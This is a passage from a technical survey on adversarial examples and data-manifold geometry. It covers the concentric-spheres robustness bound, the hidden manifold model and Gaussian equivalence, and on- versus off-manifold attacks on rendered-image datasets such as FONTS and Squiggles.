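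The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shapes have the least boundary for their size. It implies that a set of errors of fixed total size is farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere when it forms a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. A cap containing 1% of the sphere therefore begins at a height of only 2.33/√d, while most other points lie within about 2/√d of the equator. Any other arrangement puts the errors even closer, on average, to the other points.

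For small steps, the average distance to the best cap is close to Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. At an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.104 in 500 dimensions and 0.010 in 50,000. The radial distance to the ideal boundary is 0.15 in every dimension, so at this error rate, errors along the sphere must be closer on average than the ideal boundary once d exceeds about 240.

Increasing robustness requires a much lower error rate. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.104 to 0.208 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the perfect quadratic network.

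To see how close trained networks come to the optimum, Gilmer and colleagues tested the quadratic network, the small ReLU network and a ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters. They used training sets of 1,000 points or more and measured each network throughout training, as long as its error rate was high enough to measure. All three came close to the largest possible distance to the nearest error for their error rate. The search doesn't always find the nearest error, so it overestimates some distances, and a few were slightly above the theoretical maximum.

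For the quadratic network, the gradient calculation suggests why. Let m be 1 minus the mean coefficient and s the standard deviation of the coefficients. Based on the tangential slope, the distance along the sphere to an error is about m/(2s). The weighted average of the coefficients has standard deviation s√(2/d) across random points, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about m/(s√(2/d)). Combining the two gives a distance of Φ⁻¹(p)/√(2d), about 71% of the optimum, regardless of m and s. The estimate assumes that many coefficients contribute and that the step is short.

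The ReLU network trained on 50 million points is too accurate for such a comparison, but its test results put an upper limit of 3 in 10 million on its error rate. At that rate, the best possible average distance would be about 0.22, and at a lower rate it would be larger. The measured distance of 0.18 is therefore at most about four fifths of the best possible, so the error rate does not fully explain the network's vulnerability.

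The theorem gives only an upper limit on robustness. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) presents a method for turning an accurate classifier into one with guaranteed robustness, and uses the concentric spheres as a thought experiment. The guaranteed perturbation size falls short of the isoperimetric optimum by a factor that depends on the original and target error rates and is moderate when they are similar. The guarantee may be unsatisfactory for networks as accurate as those trained on the spheres, whose error rates can be far below the target.

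### Does the bound apply to other data?

The proof relies on the symmetry of the sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues tested whether anything similar could hold for MNIST. They looked for a set of inputs that contains 1% of the images but is far from the rest, and found one by cutting the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the images vary most. The average distance from an image to this set is 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for a standard convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, and an estimated 5.0 for a published network designed for robustness, with a 1.4% error rate. An error rate of around 1% therefore doesn't force errors on MNIST to be as close as the standard network's. The constructed set does not come from a trained classifier, so it leaves open why networks' errors are so close to the images.

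*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises later related theorems. One extends the result to any imperfect classifier on sufficiently concentrated data distributions, meaning those where nearly all points lie close to even a small set. Another shows that even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples on the unit hypercube, provided the probability density of each class is bounded. A third shows that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is sufficiently localised. The summary also attributes to Gilmer and colleagues the claim that adversarial examples exist on the concentric spheres "even for an optimal classifier". That is wrong, because a classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors within 0.15 of either sphere, and their theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors.

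*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. According to the text, the mechanism alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples, because real images are not uniformly distributed on a sphere and may lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

### Too few samples, or the wrong kind of network?

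Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres as "under-sampled", unlike their own CIRCLES and PLANES datasets. If so, the errors on the manifold could just be a failure to generalise from too little data.

They are clearly right by the standard of coverage. Even with 25 million training points on each sphere, a new point is typically more than 1.2 away from the nearest training point. Their sampling theorem guarantees that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct everywhere on the spheres if every point on them is within 0.3 of a training point. Meeting that condition in 500 dimensions would take more than 10²⁶⁰ points.

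But classifiers can succeed without coverage. The quadratic network became perfect after training on 50 million points, while the ReLU network trained on the same points still made errors. According to *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), a method that builds features from the distances between data points needs only a modest sample. In high dimensions these distances are almost constant: about 1.41 between two inner points, 1.64 between an inner and an outer point, and 1.84 between two outer points. Small perturbations don't close the gaps, because moving a point by ε changes each of its distances by at most ε. The resulting classifier makes almost no errors on ordinary or adversarial inputs. This is consistent with the bound, which permits robustness when errors are extremely rare.

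The undersampling objection therefore holds for ReLU networks, but the task is not impossible. Both successful methods suit the problem unusually well, since a quadratic function can represent the squared length exactly and the distances between random points depend almost entirely on the points' lengths. A ReLU network, by contrast, has to approximate a round boundary with flat pieces.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 7 gives a lower bound on the number of linear regions a ReLU network needs to separate two spheres, where a linear region is a part of input space on which the network is linear. The printed formula gives about 10⁷² regions for a network that merely separates these two spheres. The proof uses the area of the sphere midway between the classes, but its argument supports only the area of a smaller sphere, and correcting this lowers the number to about 10⁴². The corrected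 bound does not show that the network was too small, because a single layer of 1,000 ReLU units can divide a 500-dimensional space into about 10³⁰⁰ regions. The result suggests that a perfect ReLU boundary is complicated, but leaves open whether training can find one.

### What counts as a small change

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that an imperceptible perturbation is undefined for the spheres, because the points do not represent images or sounds. People can't do the task in high dimensions, so human judgement can't establish that an error is blatant. Kindermans and Staats add that the two classes lie on disconnected surfaces, so the true boundary between them is off the manifold. It is therefore impossible to measure a misclassified point's distance to the boundary along the manifold, which would indicate whether the point was a hard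 case. On their own rendered images of curves, where that distance can be measured, errors along the manifold were rare and mostly occurred on hard cases.

The label on the spheres doesn't depend on perception, so a misclassified point is an error whether or not anyone could notice the change. It is less clear whether these errors are close to the data. The mean distance to an on-manifold error, 0.18, is small compared with the 1.41 between random points but larger than the 0.15 between a data point and the ideal boundary. An attacker allowed to move 0.18 in any direction could therefore cross even the ideal boundary by moving radially. An attacker limited to 0.15 could not move far enough to reach the average on-manifold error, but could reach the average error between the spheres, which is 0.08 away.

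The best boundary between two concentric spheres also depends on whether we measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length or by its largest change to any coordinate (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 1). With radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary under the largest-change measure passes within a Euclidean distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, at the points where the sphere meets the coordinate axes. A network that learned this boundary perfectly would look fragile in a Euclidean test. The choice of measure on the spheres is purely a convention, whereas for images human vision gives at least some reason to prefer one measure to another.

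## Hidden-manifold models: curved data with a solvable theory

The concentric spheres are curved but have only one normal direction, while the circles have many, almost all of which lie outside the span of the data. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) introduced the hidden manifold model, which generates data that have a low intrinsic dimension but span the whole input space, in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*. The model is simple enough for a mathematical theory of training.

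### The generator and its tangents

The generator draws k latent factors c₁, …, c_k independently from a standard normal distribution. A fixed k × d matrix F, whose entries also come from a standard normal distribution, mixes them into d numbers:

uᵢ = (c₁F₁ᵢ + … + c_kF_kᵢ)/√k.

A nonlinear function f then acts on each uᵢ separately, giving the input coordinates xᵢ = f(uᵢ). A second network with fixed random weights computes the label from c alone, so the label depends only on the position along the manifold. If f were the identity, the data would fill the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of F, but a nonlinear f bends that subspace.

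Differentiating xᵢ with respect to the latent factor c_r gives f′(uᵢ)F_rᵢ/√k. Up to the factor 1/√k, the r-th tangent vector is the r-th row of F with each coordinate i multiplied by the slope f′(uᵢ). These slopes change from point to point on the manifold, so the tangent space turns. If f is a ReLU, f′(uᵢ) is 1 where uᵢ is positive and 0 where it is negative. The tangent vectors are then the rows of F with about half their coordinates set to zero, and the manifold consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

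Many of the experiments by Goldt and colleagues use the sign function, for which this calculation fails because the slope is undefined at uᵢ = 0 and zero everywhere else. Every input coordinate is 1 or −1, so each input is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and a small change in c either leaves the input in place or makes a coordinate jump by 2. With k = 10 and d = 784, the generator can reach about 6 × 10²⁰ of the cube's 10²³⁶ corners. This set is highly structured, but its points are isolated and have no tangent directions, so a gradient can't be split into tangent and normal parts. Measuring normal sensitivity requires a smooth f or a ReLU.

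### Normal weights that other data points train

The smallest example has one latent factor c, two input coordinates, F = (1, −1) and a ReLU. Positive values of c give the inputs (c, 0) and negative values give (0, −c), so the data form an L along the two positive half-axes. At (1, 0) the vertical direction is normal to the data. If the label is c and the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, fitting the horizontal arm requires w₁ = 1 and fitting the vertical arm requires w₂ = −1, so the model has a normal slope of −1 at (1, 0). If the label were |c|, the normal slope would be +1. In both cases the labels on the vertical arm determine the normal slope, and the initial weights have no influence once training has converged.

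The same thing happens in high dimensions. When the label is the latent factor c₁ and d is much larger than k, a linear model with weights wᵢ = (2√k/d)F₁ᵢ recovers c₁ well, because the product F₁ᵢxᵢ averages c₁/(2√k) over the coordinates. At k = 10 and d = 784, the typical error is about 0.17, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for c₁.

At any data point, about half the coordinates are zero because their uᵢ is negative. The tangent vectors are also zero in those coordinates, which makes them normal directions at that point. The same coordinates are positive at other data points, where recovering c₁ requires their weights. Half of the model's squared gradient is therefore normal at a typical point. That fraction is well below the random baseline of 0.987, so the model is much better aligned with the manifold than chance. None of the remaining normal sensitivity is left over from initialisation.

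The normal gradient norm in this example is √(2k/d), or 0.16. It shrinks as d grows because the model averages over more coordinates. When the data lie on a subspace, the gradient from untrained weights instead approaches a constant as codimension grows.

Parts of the subspace theorem fail for these examples. Every gradient step for a first-layer neuron is still a weighted sum of training inputs, but d or more inputs now generally span the whole space, so no component of the first-layer weights has to stay at its initial value. One of the experiments by Goldt and colleagues used 76 training examples per input coordinate, well above this threshold. The proof also requires the normal parts of the weights to be independent of what the network learns, and they no longer are. The single direction that changes the answer at every data point has no counterpart here, because that direction relies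 on a set of normal directions that all points share. Smaller initial weights are not guaranteed to reduce the normal response either.

Like the linear model, a network can still be sensitive in normal directions. The size of that sensitivity now depends on the labels and the shape of the whole manifold, which makes the open problem posed by Melamed and colleagues hard.

### Gaussian equivalence

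The theory relies on a result that Goldt and colleagues call the Gaussian Equivalence Property. Each first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of input coordinates, w · x/√d, and the label depends on a few weighted sums of latent factors. The test error therefore depends only on the joint distribution of these sums, even when x itself has a complicated distribution.

The sums of latent factors are Gaussian because the factors are. The input coordinates usually aren't Gaussian, but they are only weakly dependent. For i ≠ j, uᵢ and uⱼ have a correlation of order 1/√k, so the covariance of f(uᵢ) and f(uⱼ) is close to b² times that correlation, where b is the average of u f(u) over a standard normal u. Averages of products of more coordinates factor into products over pairs, as they do for Gaussian variables. All the sums are therefore jointly Gaussian in the limit where k and d grow in proportion.

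Besides b, only two other averages of f affect the result: the average of f(u), called a, and the average of f(u)². Goldt and colleagues check the property for products of up to four sums and leave a full proof to later work. They also assume that the overlaps between the network's weights and the rows of F stay moderate.

For the neurons, each coordinate is then equivalent to a + buᵢ plus independent noise of variance

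s² = (average of f²) − a² − b².

So the curved data have the same effect as data on a flat k-dimensional subspace with noise in every direction. The amount of noise depends on how far f is from linear. The last column of the table gives the approximate variance along the rows of F for k = 100 and d = 10,000, a size at which Goldt and colleagues tested the theory.

| f(u) | b² | Equivalent noise variance s² | Variance along the rows of F |
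|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| erf(u/√2), a smooth S-shaped curve | 0.318 | 0.015 | 32 |
| ReLU | 0.250 | 0.091 | 25 |
| Sign | 0.637 | 0.363 | 64 |

This connects the hidden manifold model with the earlier results on noise in linear regression, where the initial weights fade at a rate of s². With the identity, the initial weights outside the span of F's rows never fade. With the S-shaped curve, they fade about 2,000 times more slowly than the model learns along those rows. A slightly curved manifold can therefore behave like a subspace for most of a training run, even though it spans the input space.

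The directions outside the span of F's rows differ from the manifold's normal directions. With a ReLU, each tangent vector makes an angle of about 45° with that span, so the equivalent noise includes movement along the manifold as well as perpendicular variation. The equivalence describes only sums over the whole dataset, not the neighbourhood of a single point. It is also less accurate for k = 10, where the leftover variance is spread unevenly across directions.

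This property lets Goldt and colleagues follow a two-layer network through one-pass training. Each step uses a new example, which is independent of the current weights, so the property applies at each step. The expected change in each covariance is a Gaussian average, which gives a closed set of equations that predict the test error at any time during training. The equations track the weights separately along each principal direction of F, but they reduce to a few ordinary differential equations when k/d is below about 0.2. Estimates of k/d for image datasets are far below this limit, at about 14/784 for MNIST and 35/3072 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

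Goldt and colleagues compared the predictions with simulated training. As they raised the number of latent factors from 25 to 200, the final test errors in the simulations approached the predicted values. The equations also remained accurate when F was a fixed Hadamard matrix, an orderly array of 1s and −1s, instead of a random matrix.

For a two-layer network, the squared length of the input gradient depends on the overlaps between the neurons' weight vectors, which the equations track. Splitting the gradient into components along and perpendicular to the manifold would also require the overlaps between the weights and the tangent vectors at the point where the gradient is taken, which Goldt and colleagues do not calculate.

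### Two networks with different starting weights

The first version of the paper (2019) includes an experiment on behaviour off the manifold that the main text of the final version (December 2020) omits. Goldt and colleagues trained pairs of two-layer networks on the same task, starting from independent random weights, until the test error stopped changing. They then counted how often the two networks in a pair classified an input differently, both on new inputs of the same kind as the training data and on inputs whose coordinates were independent Gaussian numbers. Two unrelated classifiers would disagree on about half of the inputs.

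The table summarises the results. K is the number of hidden units in the trained networks, and the hidden-manifold data have ten latent factors.

| Training inputs | Labels depend on | Disagreement on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x, through a network of 4 units | near zero once K is at least 4 |
| Hidden manifold, f = sign | x, through a network of 4 units | near zero once K is at least 4 |
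| Hidden manifold, f = sign | c, through a network of 1 unit | rises with K to about one half |
| Subspace, f = identity | x, through a network of 1 unit | about one half |
| MNIST | whether the digit is odd or even | rises with K |

On both MNIST test images and hidden-manifold inputs with labels computed from c, networks with three or more hidden units disagreed with each other at roughly the rate of their own test error. They learned nearly the same answers on the data and increasingly different answers elsewhere. Replacing the sign function with a ReLU gave the same pattern.

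The subspace row shows the effect of weights that training leaves at their initial values. When a sign function or a ReLU bends the subspace and the labels still depend on x, the disagreement disappears. Data from ten latent factors are then enough to determine the weights in every direction of the input space. This is good evidence that the span of the data, rather than its intrinsic dimension, determines which weights training can change.

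But the networks disagree again when the labels depend on c, although the span is just as large. Untrained weights probably aren't the cause, because Goldt and colleagues also trained ReLU networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and the disagreement within a pair still exceeded each network's test error on the structured inputs. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but a more likely one is that small networks acting on x can't reproduce these labels exactly, so different starting weights lead to different approximations that agree on the data and diverge away from it.

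In a further control, a four-unit network that had learned the MNIST task with an error of about 5% labelled Gaussian inputs. Networks trained on this data behaved like those in the first row of the table. Goldt and colleagues conclude that a realistic model needs both structured inputs and labels that depend on the latent factors.

These results concern inputs very far from the data. In 784 dimensions, a Gaussian input is typically about 40 away from an input made by the sign generator, which is as far as two generated inputs are from each other, and more than 30 away from the nearest input the generator can produce with ten latent factors. Two networks could disagree at that distance even if both were flat in the normal directions near the data, and they could agree everywhere while sharing a steep normal slope. The disagreement rate therefore doesn't measure the normal derivative at the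 data, which doesn't exist for the sign generator.

The disagreement may also not be an error. Goldt and colleagues regard the manifold as the "world" of the task and suggest either not giving a network inputs from outside it or training the network to reject them. Neither suggestion would help with a step normal to the manifold that is too small to see.

The final version also reports similarities between how networks learn from the model's data and from natural images. On hidden-manifold data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, large networks first reach the test error of small ones and then improve on it. Across 100 training runs, networks that have made one pass through CIFAR10 almost always classify some images correctly and almost never classify others correctly. The same happens with structured synthetic inputs but not with Gaussian ones. None of these comparisons tests how networks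 respond to a small step off the manifold.

### Measurements of robustness

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the normal gradient of networks trained on hidden-manifold data. The closest theory is the analysis of robustness in *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021), which uses the same type of generator, x = φ(Wz), where z holds the latent factors and W plays the role of F. The analysis requires the slope of φ to stay above a positive constant, which excludes both the sign function and the ReLU.

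They prove that the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy also approaches the best possible accuracy under attack if the smallest nonzero singular value of W grows fast enough with d. This singular value is the smallest distance that a unit change in the latent factors produces before φ is applied. In the hidden manifold model, it is about √(d/k) when d is much larger than k, so a perturbation of fixed size corresponds to a smaller and smaller change in the latent factors as d grows.

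This doesn't contradict the experiments on CIRCLES, where robustness fell as the ambient dimension rose, because the coordinates added to CIRCLES are always zero and don't move the classes further apart. The theorem also concerns the best classifier, not the one that ordinary training finds. Javanmard and Mehrabi construct another classifier whose errors under attack exceed its ordinary errors by a constant amount in any dimension, so the structure of the data alone doesn't make every classifier robust. They also prove that adversarial training, which needs no knowledge of the manifold, gives classifiers that are both accurate and robust in their setting.

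Even the optimal classifier for these models generally has a gradient component normal to the manifold. Its formula inverts φ coordinate by coordinate, so its gradient contains the factor 1/φ′(uᵢ), while the tangent vectors contain φ′(uᵢ). The gradient is guaranteed to lie in the tangent space only if φ′ is constant.

Work on random-feature models, which keep a random first layer fixed and train only the output weights, doesn't separate tangent from normal directions either. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that classifiers with Gaussian random features became steadily more robust as the number of features grew, which casts doubt on an earlier theory by Hassani and Javanmard in which extra features reduce robustness. With Laplacian features and a squared loss, robustness varied erratically. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) analyses how sensitive random-feature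 models are to changes in their input. It mentions a related measure that discards the normal part of the gradient by projecting it onto the sphere on which the data lie.

Yoshino (2023), in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine*, simulated deep networks of sign units on data from the hidden manifold model and found that they generalised better when the data had fewer latent factors. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same model to test how many patterns a memory network can store, after first checking the overlaps between patterns to confirm that the manifold structure is present.

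### Data that fill a tube around the manifold

All data in the hidden manifold model lie on the manifold, so they don't determine the correct derivative in directions normal to it. Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, study a regression problem in which the data do determine this derivative. Each input is X = Q + Z, where Q is a point on an unknown manifold and Z is a normal displacement of length at most R, with R small enough that Q is the unique nearest point on the manifold to X. The average response is f(Q), so it doesn't depend on Z.

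Moving in a normal direction leaves the nearest point unchanged, so the correct normal derivative is zero throughout the tube. The tangent derivative can vary with the displacement. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the function (2x₁ + x₂)/√(x₁² + x₂²) depends only on the nearest point. At (0.6, 0.8, 0), its gradient is tangent to the circle and has length 1. If the input moves outwards to a distance of 1.25 from the centre, the gradient keeps its direction but its length falls to 0.8, because the same step now covers a smaller angle.

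The zero derivative also helps with estimation. If the tangent space is known, an estimator can average over a neighbourhood that is narrow along the manifold but wide enough in the normal directions to span the tube. The extra width adds data without adding bias, because the response is constant in those directions. At small scales, the inputs in the tube spread out in every direction and obscure the manifold, so Wu and Maggioni estimate the tangent spaces from inputs with similar responses and refine them using local slopes. Under their assumptions, the squared prediction error with n examples falls as n^(−4/(m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the intrinsic dimension. The exponent doesn't depend on the ambient dimension.

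On a flat manifold, this is the earlier problem of training with noise in the normal directions. On a curved manifold, the same weights have to produce a zero derivative in normal directions that change from point to point. Any normal sensitivity left in a trained network would then be a measurable error, rather than a result of labels that don't specify the response in those directions. Wu and Maggioni's estimator uses local regression, so their experiments don't show how a neural network would perform. They note that Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed transformers under a similar model but ran no regression tests on a curved manifold.

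## Rendered images with known latent factors

A renderer is a program that draws an image from a few numbers, such as the position and size of an object. The researcher knows the manifold exactly, as with the spheres and the hidden-manifold data, but people can also look at rendered images and try the task themselves.

### Differentiating a picture

Take a soft white blob centred at c = (c₁, c₂) on a black background. Its brightness at the pixel with position p is

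I(p) = exp(−‖p − c‖²/(2s²)),

where s sets the size, so the latent factors are c₁, c₂ and s. The derivative with respect to c₁ is

I(p) (p₁ − c₁)/s².

This derivative is an image, positive to the right of the centre and negative to the left, and adding a little of it to the original moves the blob to the right. The derivative with respect to s is I(p)‖p − c‖²/s³, a ring, and adding a little of it makes the blob grow. If the blob can also stretch into an ellipse, the derivative with respect to the stretch gives a fourth image. On a 64 × 64 grid, each of these images is a list of 4,096 numbers, and together they form the columns of the generator's Jacobian J_g. For a more complicated renderer, software can compute the Jacobian by applying the chain rule through the whole program, as long as every step has a derivative.

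### A hard edge has no tangent

Most objects in images have sharp edges, and for these the derivative does not exist. Suppose a white disc of radius r moves a small distance t. The old and new images differ only on two thin crescents with a total area of about 4rt. The distance between the images is the square root of the squared brightness difference summed over the plane, which is 2√(rt) here. The table compares a disc of radius 1 with the soft blob.

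| Shift t | Change in disc image | Change divided by t | Change in blob image | Change divided by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 200 | 0.000125 | 1.25 |

The ratio in the last column converges to the length of the tangent vector for the blob but grows without limit for the disc. *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) shows that this growth occurs wherever a latent factor moves an edge, and that no other choice of latent factors prevents it.

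The square root also determines the shape of the manifold. A shift of t gives a squared distance of 4rt and a shift of 2t gives 8rt, so by Pythagoras two successive shifts of length t are at right angles to each other in image space. This is true however small t is, so the path never straightens out when magnified the way a smooth curve does.

Blurring the images restores the tangents, but they depend on the amount of blur. For a disc blurred with a Gaussian of standard deviation s, Wakin and colleagues prove that reducing the blur from s to αs turns the tangent plane by an angle whose cosine approaches √(2α/(α² + 1)) as s shrinks. When s is small, each halving of the blur turns the plane by about 26.6°, so the plane does not converge as the blur goes to zero.

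This affects measurements of normal sensitivity. If someone trains a network on images with blur s/2 but computes the tangents from images with blur s, a fifth of the squared length of every true tangent vector will count as normal to the manifold, because sin² 26.6° = 0.2.

Blur also limits how far one can follow a tangent. The tangent vector of a straight blurred edge turns by 39° when the edge moves by s, and by 68° when it moves by 2s. A straight step along the tangent therefore stays close to the manifold only while the edge moves by much less than its own width.

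Wakin and colleagues found that the twisting continues down to the scale of a pixel, where the pixel grid stops it. Their test images use another form of smoothing, in which each pixel's brightness is the fraction of the pixel that the disc covers.

Blurring does not smooth the manifold where an edge appears or disappears. As a square slides out of the frame, two of its edges move until the leading one reaches the border. After that only the trailing edge moves, so the tangent turns abruptly by 45°. A cube seen exactly face-on has three rotational factors but five tangent directions, because tilting it forwards exposes a different face from tilting it backwards, as does turning it left rather than right. From a typical viewpoint, with three faces visible, there are only three tangent directions. An exact split into tangent and normal parts is therefore possible at most points of such a manifold,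 but not everywhere.

### dSprites and 3D Shapes

Two standard sets of rendered images were designed to test whether a model can recover the latent factors from the images alone, not for work on derivatives.

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 × 64 pixels, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. There are 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis, and every combination appears once. The *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 colour images of an object in a room. The factors are floor, wall and object hue (10 values each), size (8), shape (4) and orientation (15).

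Shape is a categorical factor in both datasets, so the images have no derivative with respect to it. The scenes behind dSprites therefore have an intrinsic dimension of four in 4,096 ambient dimensions, and those behind 3D Shapes have an intrinsic dimension of five in 12,288. The released images are isolated points on these manifolds.

The difference between neighbouring images is a poor substitute for a derivative on dSprites because the images have hard edges, even though Matthey and colleagues chose the smallest steps that still change the pixels. When a square moves one step to the right, the pixels that change lie along its left and right edges, and the next step changes a different set. The difference between an image and its left neighbour is therefore exactly perpendicular to the difference between the image and its right neighbour, although both are supposed to estimate the same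 tangent. Their average is 45° from each. Interpolation also fails, because the average of two neighbouring images contains grey pixels, which no dSprites image has.

The hue factors in 3D Shapes are easier because changing a hue moves no edges. Orientation is harder because rotating the scene moves edges and adjacent orientations are more than four degrees apart. Exact normal directions for either dataset require a new renderer with soft edges.

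Because the grid is finite, a researcher can run a network on every image and list all its errors on the grid, whereas a search along a continuous manifold can miss some.

### FONTS: letters with exact transformations

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each letter in each font, they drew 112 random combinations of translation, shear, scale and rotation, which gives 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels. They applied the transformations with a spatial transformer, a network component that interpolates between an image's pixels. The interpolation smooths the edges, so the image has a derivative with respect to each of the six transformation parameters.

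The font and the letter are fixed categories, so the manifold consists of 10,000 separate six-dimensional pieces in a 784-dimensional space, each with codimension 778.

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the nearest point on the manifold by adjusting the six parameters while keeping the letter and font fixed. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold nearly equalled the length of the perturbation. They conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles.

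A random perturbation would do the same, because only 6 of the 784 directions are tangent to the manifold. Where the manifold is locally flat, a random perturbation ends at a distance from it of 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The search also covers only one letter in one font, so the true distance to the whole manifold could be smaller. The result rules out attacks that mostly slide along the manifold, but it does not show that trained networks are more fragile in the normal directions than expected by chance.

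They also offer a theoretical argument. If the loss is constant along the manifold near a data point, its derivative in every tangent direction is zero, so the loss gradient must be normal to the manifold. This argument requires the loss to be exactly constant, but a trained network's loss is only nearly constant. With two classes and the logistic loss, the loss gradient is always parallel to the gradient of the network's output. A very confident network has a small loss gradient in all directions, but its confidence doesn't turn the gradient towards the normal space. Bordt and colleagues measured larger-than-chance tangent components, which is consistent with this objection.

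The more informative experiment compares the pixel attack above with an on-manifold attack as the training set grows. The on-manifold attack changes the transformation parameters, so the result is always another image of the same letter in the same font. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, and they followed each other closely. The success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed, except for adversarially trained networks.

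Stutz and colleagues repeated the test with attacks limited to a Euclidean length of 1.5, and the success rate was again roughly constant, though lower. The second test is useful because a limit of 0.3 per pixel allows very large perturbations, so the pixel attack might have been too strong for any difference to show.

More data from the manifold thus corrects errors on the manifold but barely changes the response off it. Untrained weights would produce this result if the manifold were a linear subspace. They are a less likely cause here because the networks are convolutional and transformed letters from 1,000 fonts probably span most of the pixel space. A simpler explanation is that new letters add no information about what the network should output for an image that isn't a letter.

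Stutz and colleagues summarize the first half of this result by calling on-manifold robustness "essentially generalization". On the concentric spheres, however, a network with no observed test errors still had errors close to typical points. The difference in intrinsic dimension, 499 for the spheres and 6 for the images, may explain this, since rare errors can lie close to most of the data only in high dimensions.

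They also trained networks on the on-manifold adversarial examples, which improved test accuracy, especially when there were few training images. Ordinary adversarial training, however, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy, which they attribute to the network having to learn noise patterns as well as the letters. They repeated these tests on real images, using learned approximations of the manifold.

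### Squiggles: how the images are made

In FONTS, as on the concentric spheres, no path along the manifold connects one class to another. In the Squiggles dataset of Kindermans and Staats, both classes lie on the same manifold. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

The simpler version, called Taylor, has 14 latent factors, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They are the coefficients of two polynomials,

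x(t) = Σᵢ aᵢtⁱ/i! and y(t) = Σᵢ bᵢtⁱ/i!,

with i from 1 to 7, and the curve is the path of (x(t), y(t)) as t runs from −3 to 3. The other version, SineNet, adds up 300 sine waves. Each has a horizontal amplitude, a vertical amplitude, a frequency and a phase, which makes 1,200 latent factors.

In both versions the generator computes 100 points along the curve. A geometry program joins them with straight segments and labels the curve by whether any two segments cross. The generator then scales the curve to fill 0.8 of the frame, centres it, and sets the brightness of each pixel to exp(−δ²), where δ is the distance to the nearest of the 100 points in pixel widths. This gives the line soft edges, which removes the edge problem. The image is a continuous function of the latent factors and is differentiable almost everywhere, with kinks where a pixel's nearest point changes.

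The number of latent factors overstates the intrinsic dimension. Multiplying all 14 Taylor coefficients by the same number only changes the curve's size, which the scaling step undoes, so at most 13 tangent directions remain. A SineNet image depends on its 1,200 factors only through the 200 coordinates of its 100 points. Scaling and centring remove three degrees of freedom, leaving at most 197 tangent directions in the 3,600-dimensional space of 60 × 60 images. The effective number is probably much smaller, because the curves are smooth and the points can't move independently.

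Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, on about 66 million SineNet images, using each image once. It classified 98.75% of the test images correctly, compared with 65.2% for always answering that the curve doesn't cross itself. Accuracy rose with the amount of training data, from 89.35% with about 33,000 images to 97.95% with about two million. Networks trained on one version of the dataset scored at least 97.59% on the other.

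### Squiggles: errors on and off the manifold

The generator can recompute the label after any change to the latent factors, which makes it possible to measure how close a curve is to the true boundary between the classes. Kindermans and Staats moved each curve through latent space towards the other class, using nine step sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8. They recorded the smallest step that changed the true label, which gives an upper limit on the distance. They chose the direction using a second network, trained on the Taylor curves, so that the measurement would be less likely to share the blind spots of the network under study.

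About 6% of ordinary test curves were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the curves the network got wrong. Many of the network's errors were on curves with a tiny loop or a near miss, which people also find hard.

They then attacked the network in latent space, again recomputing the true label each time. Even the most effective step size, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger steps reduced accuracy less. They changed the true label more often, but they also tended to move the curve away from the boundary, where it was easy to classify. The errors found this way were closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves were, but not as close as ordinary test errors.

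An attack that changed the pixels by a Euclidean distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The curves misclassified under this attack were as far from the true boundary as ordinary curves, so the errors were on easy images.

The two attack sizes are in different units, so a step of 0.075 in latent space isn't directly comparable with 0.15 in pixels. A search confined to 197 of 3,600 directions also needs steps about 4.3 times as long by chance alone. Neither point explains the gap, because the latent attack could use sizes up to 64 times its best one, and none reduced accuracy below 94.8%. It is still uncertain how good the search was. Picking the best step size for each curve separately would do at least as well as using the single best size, and a better search might find more errors.

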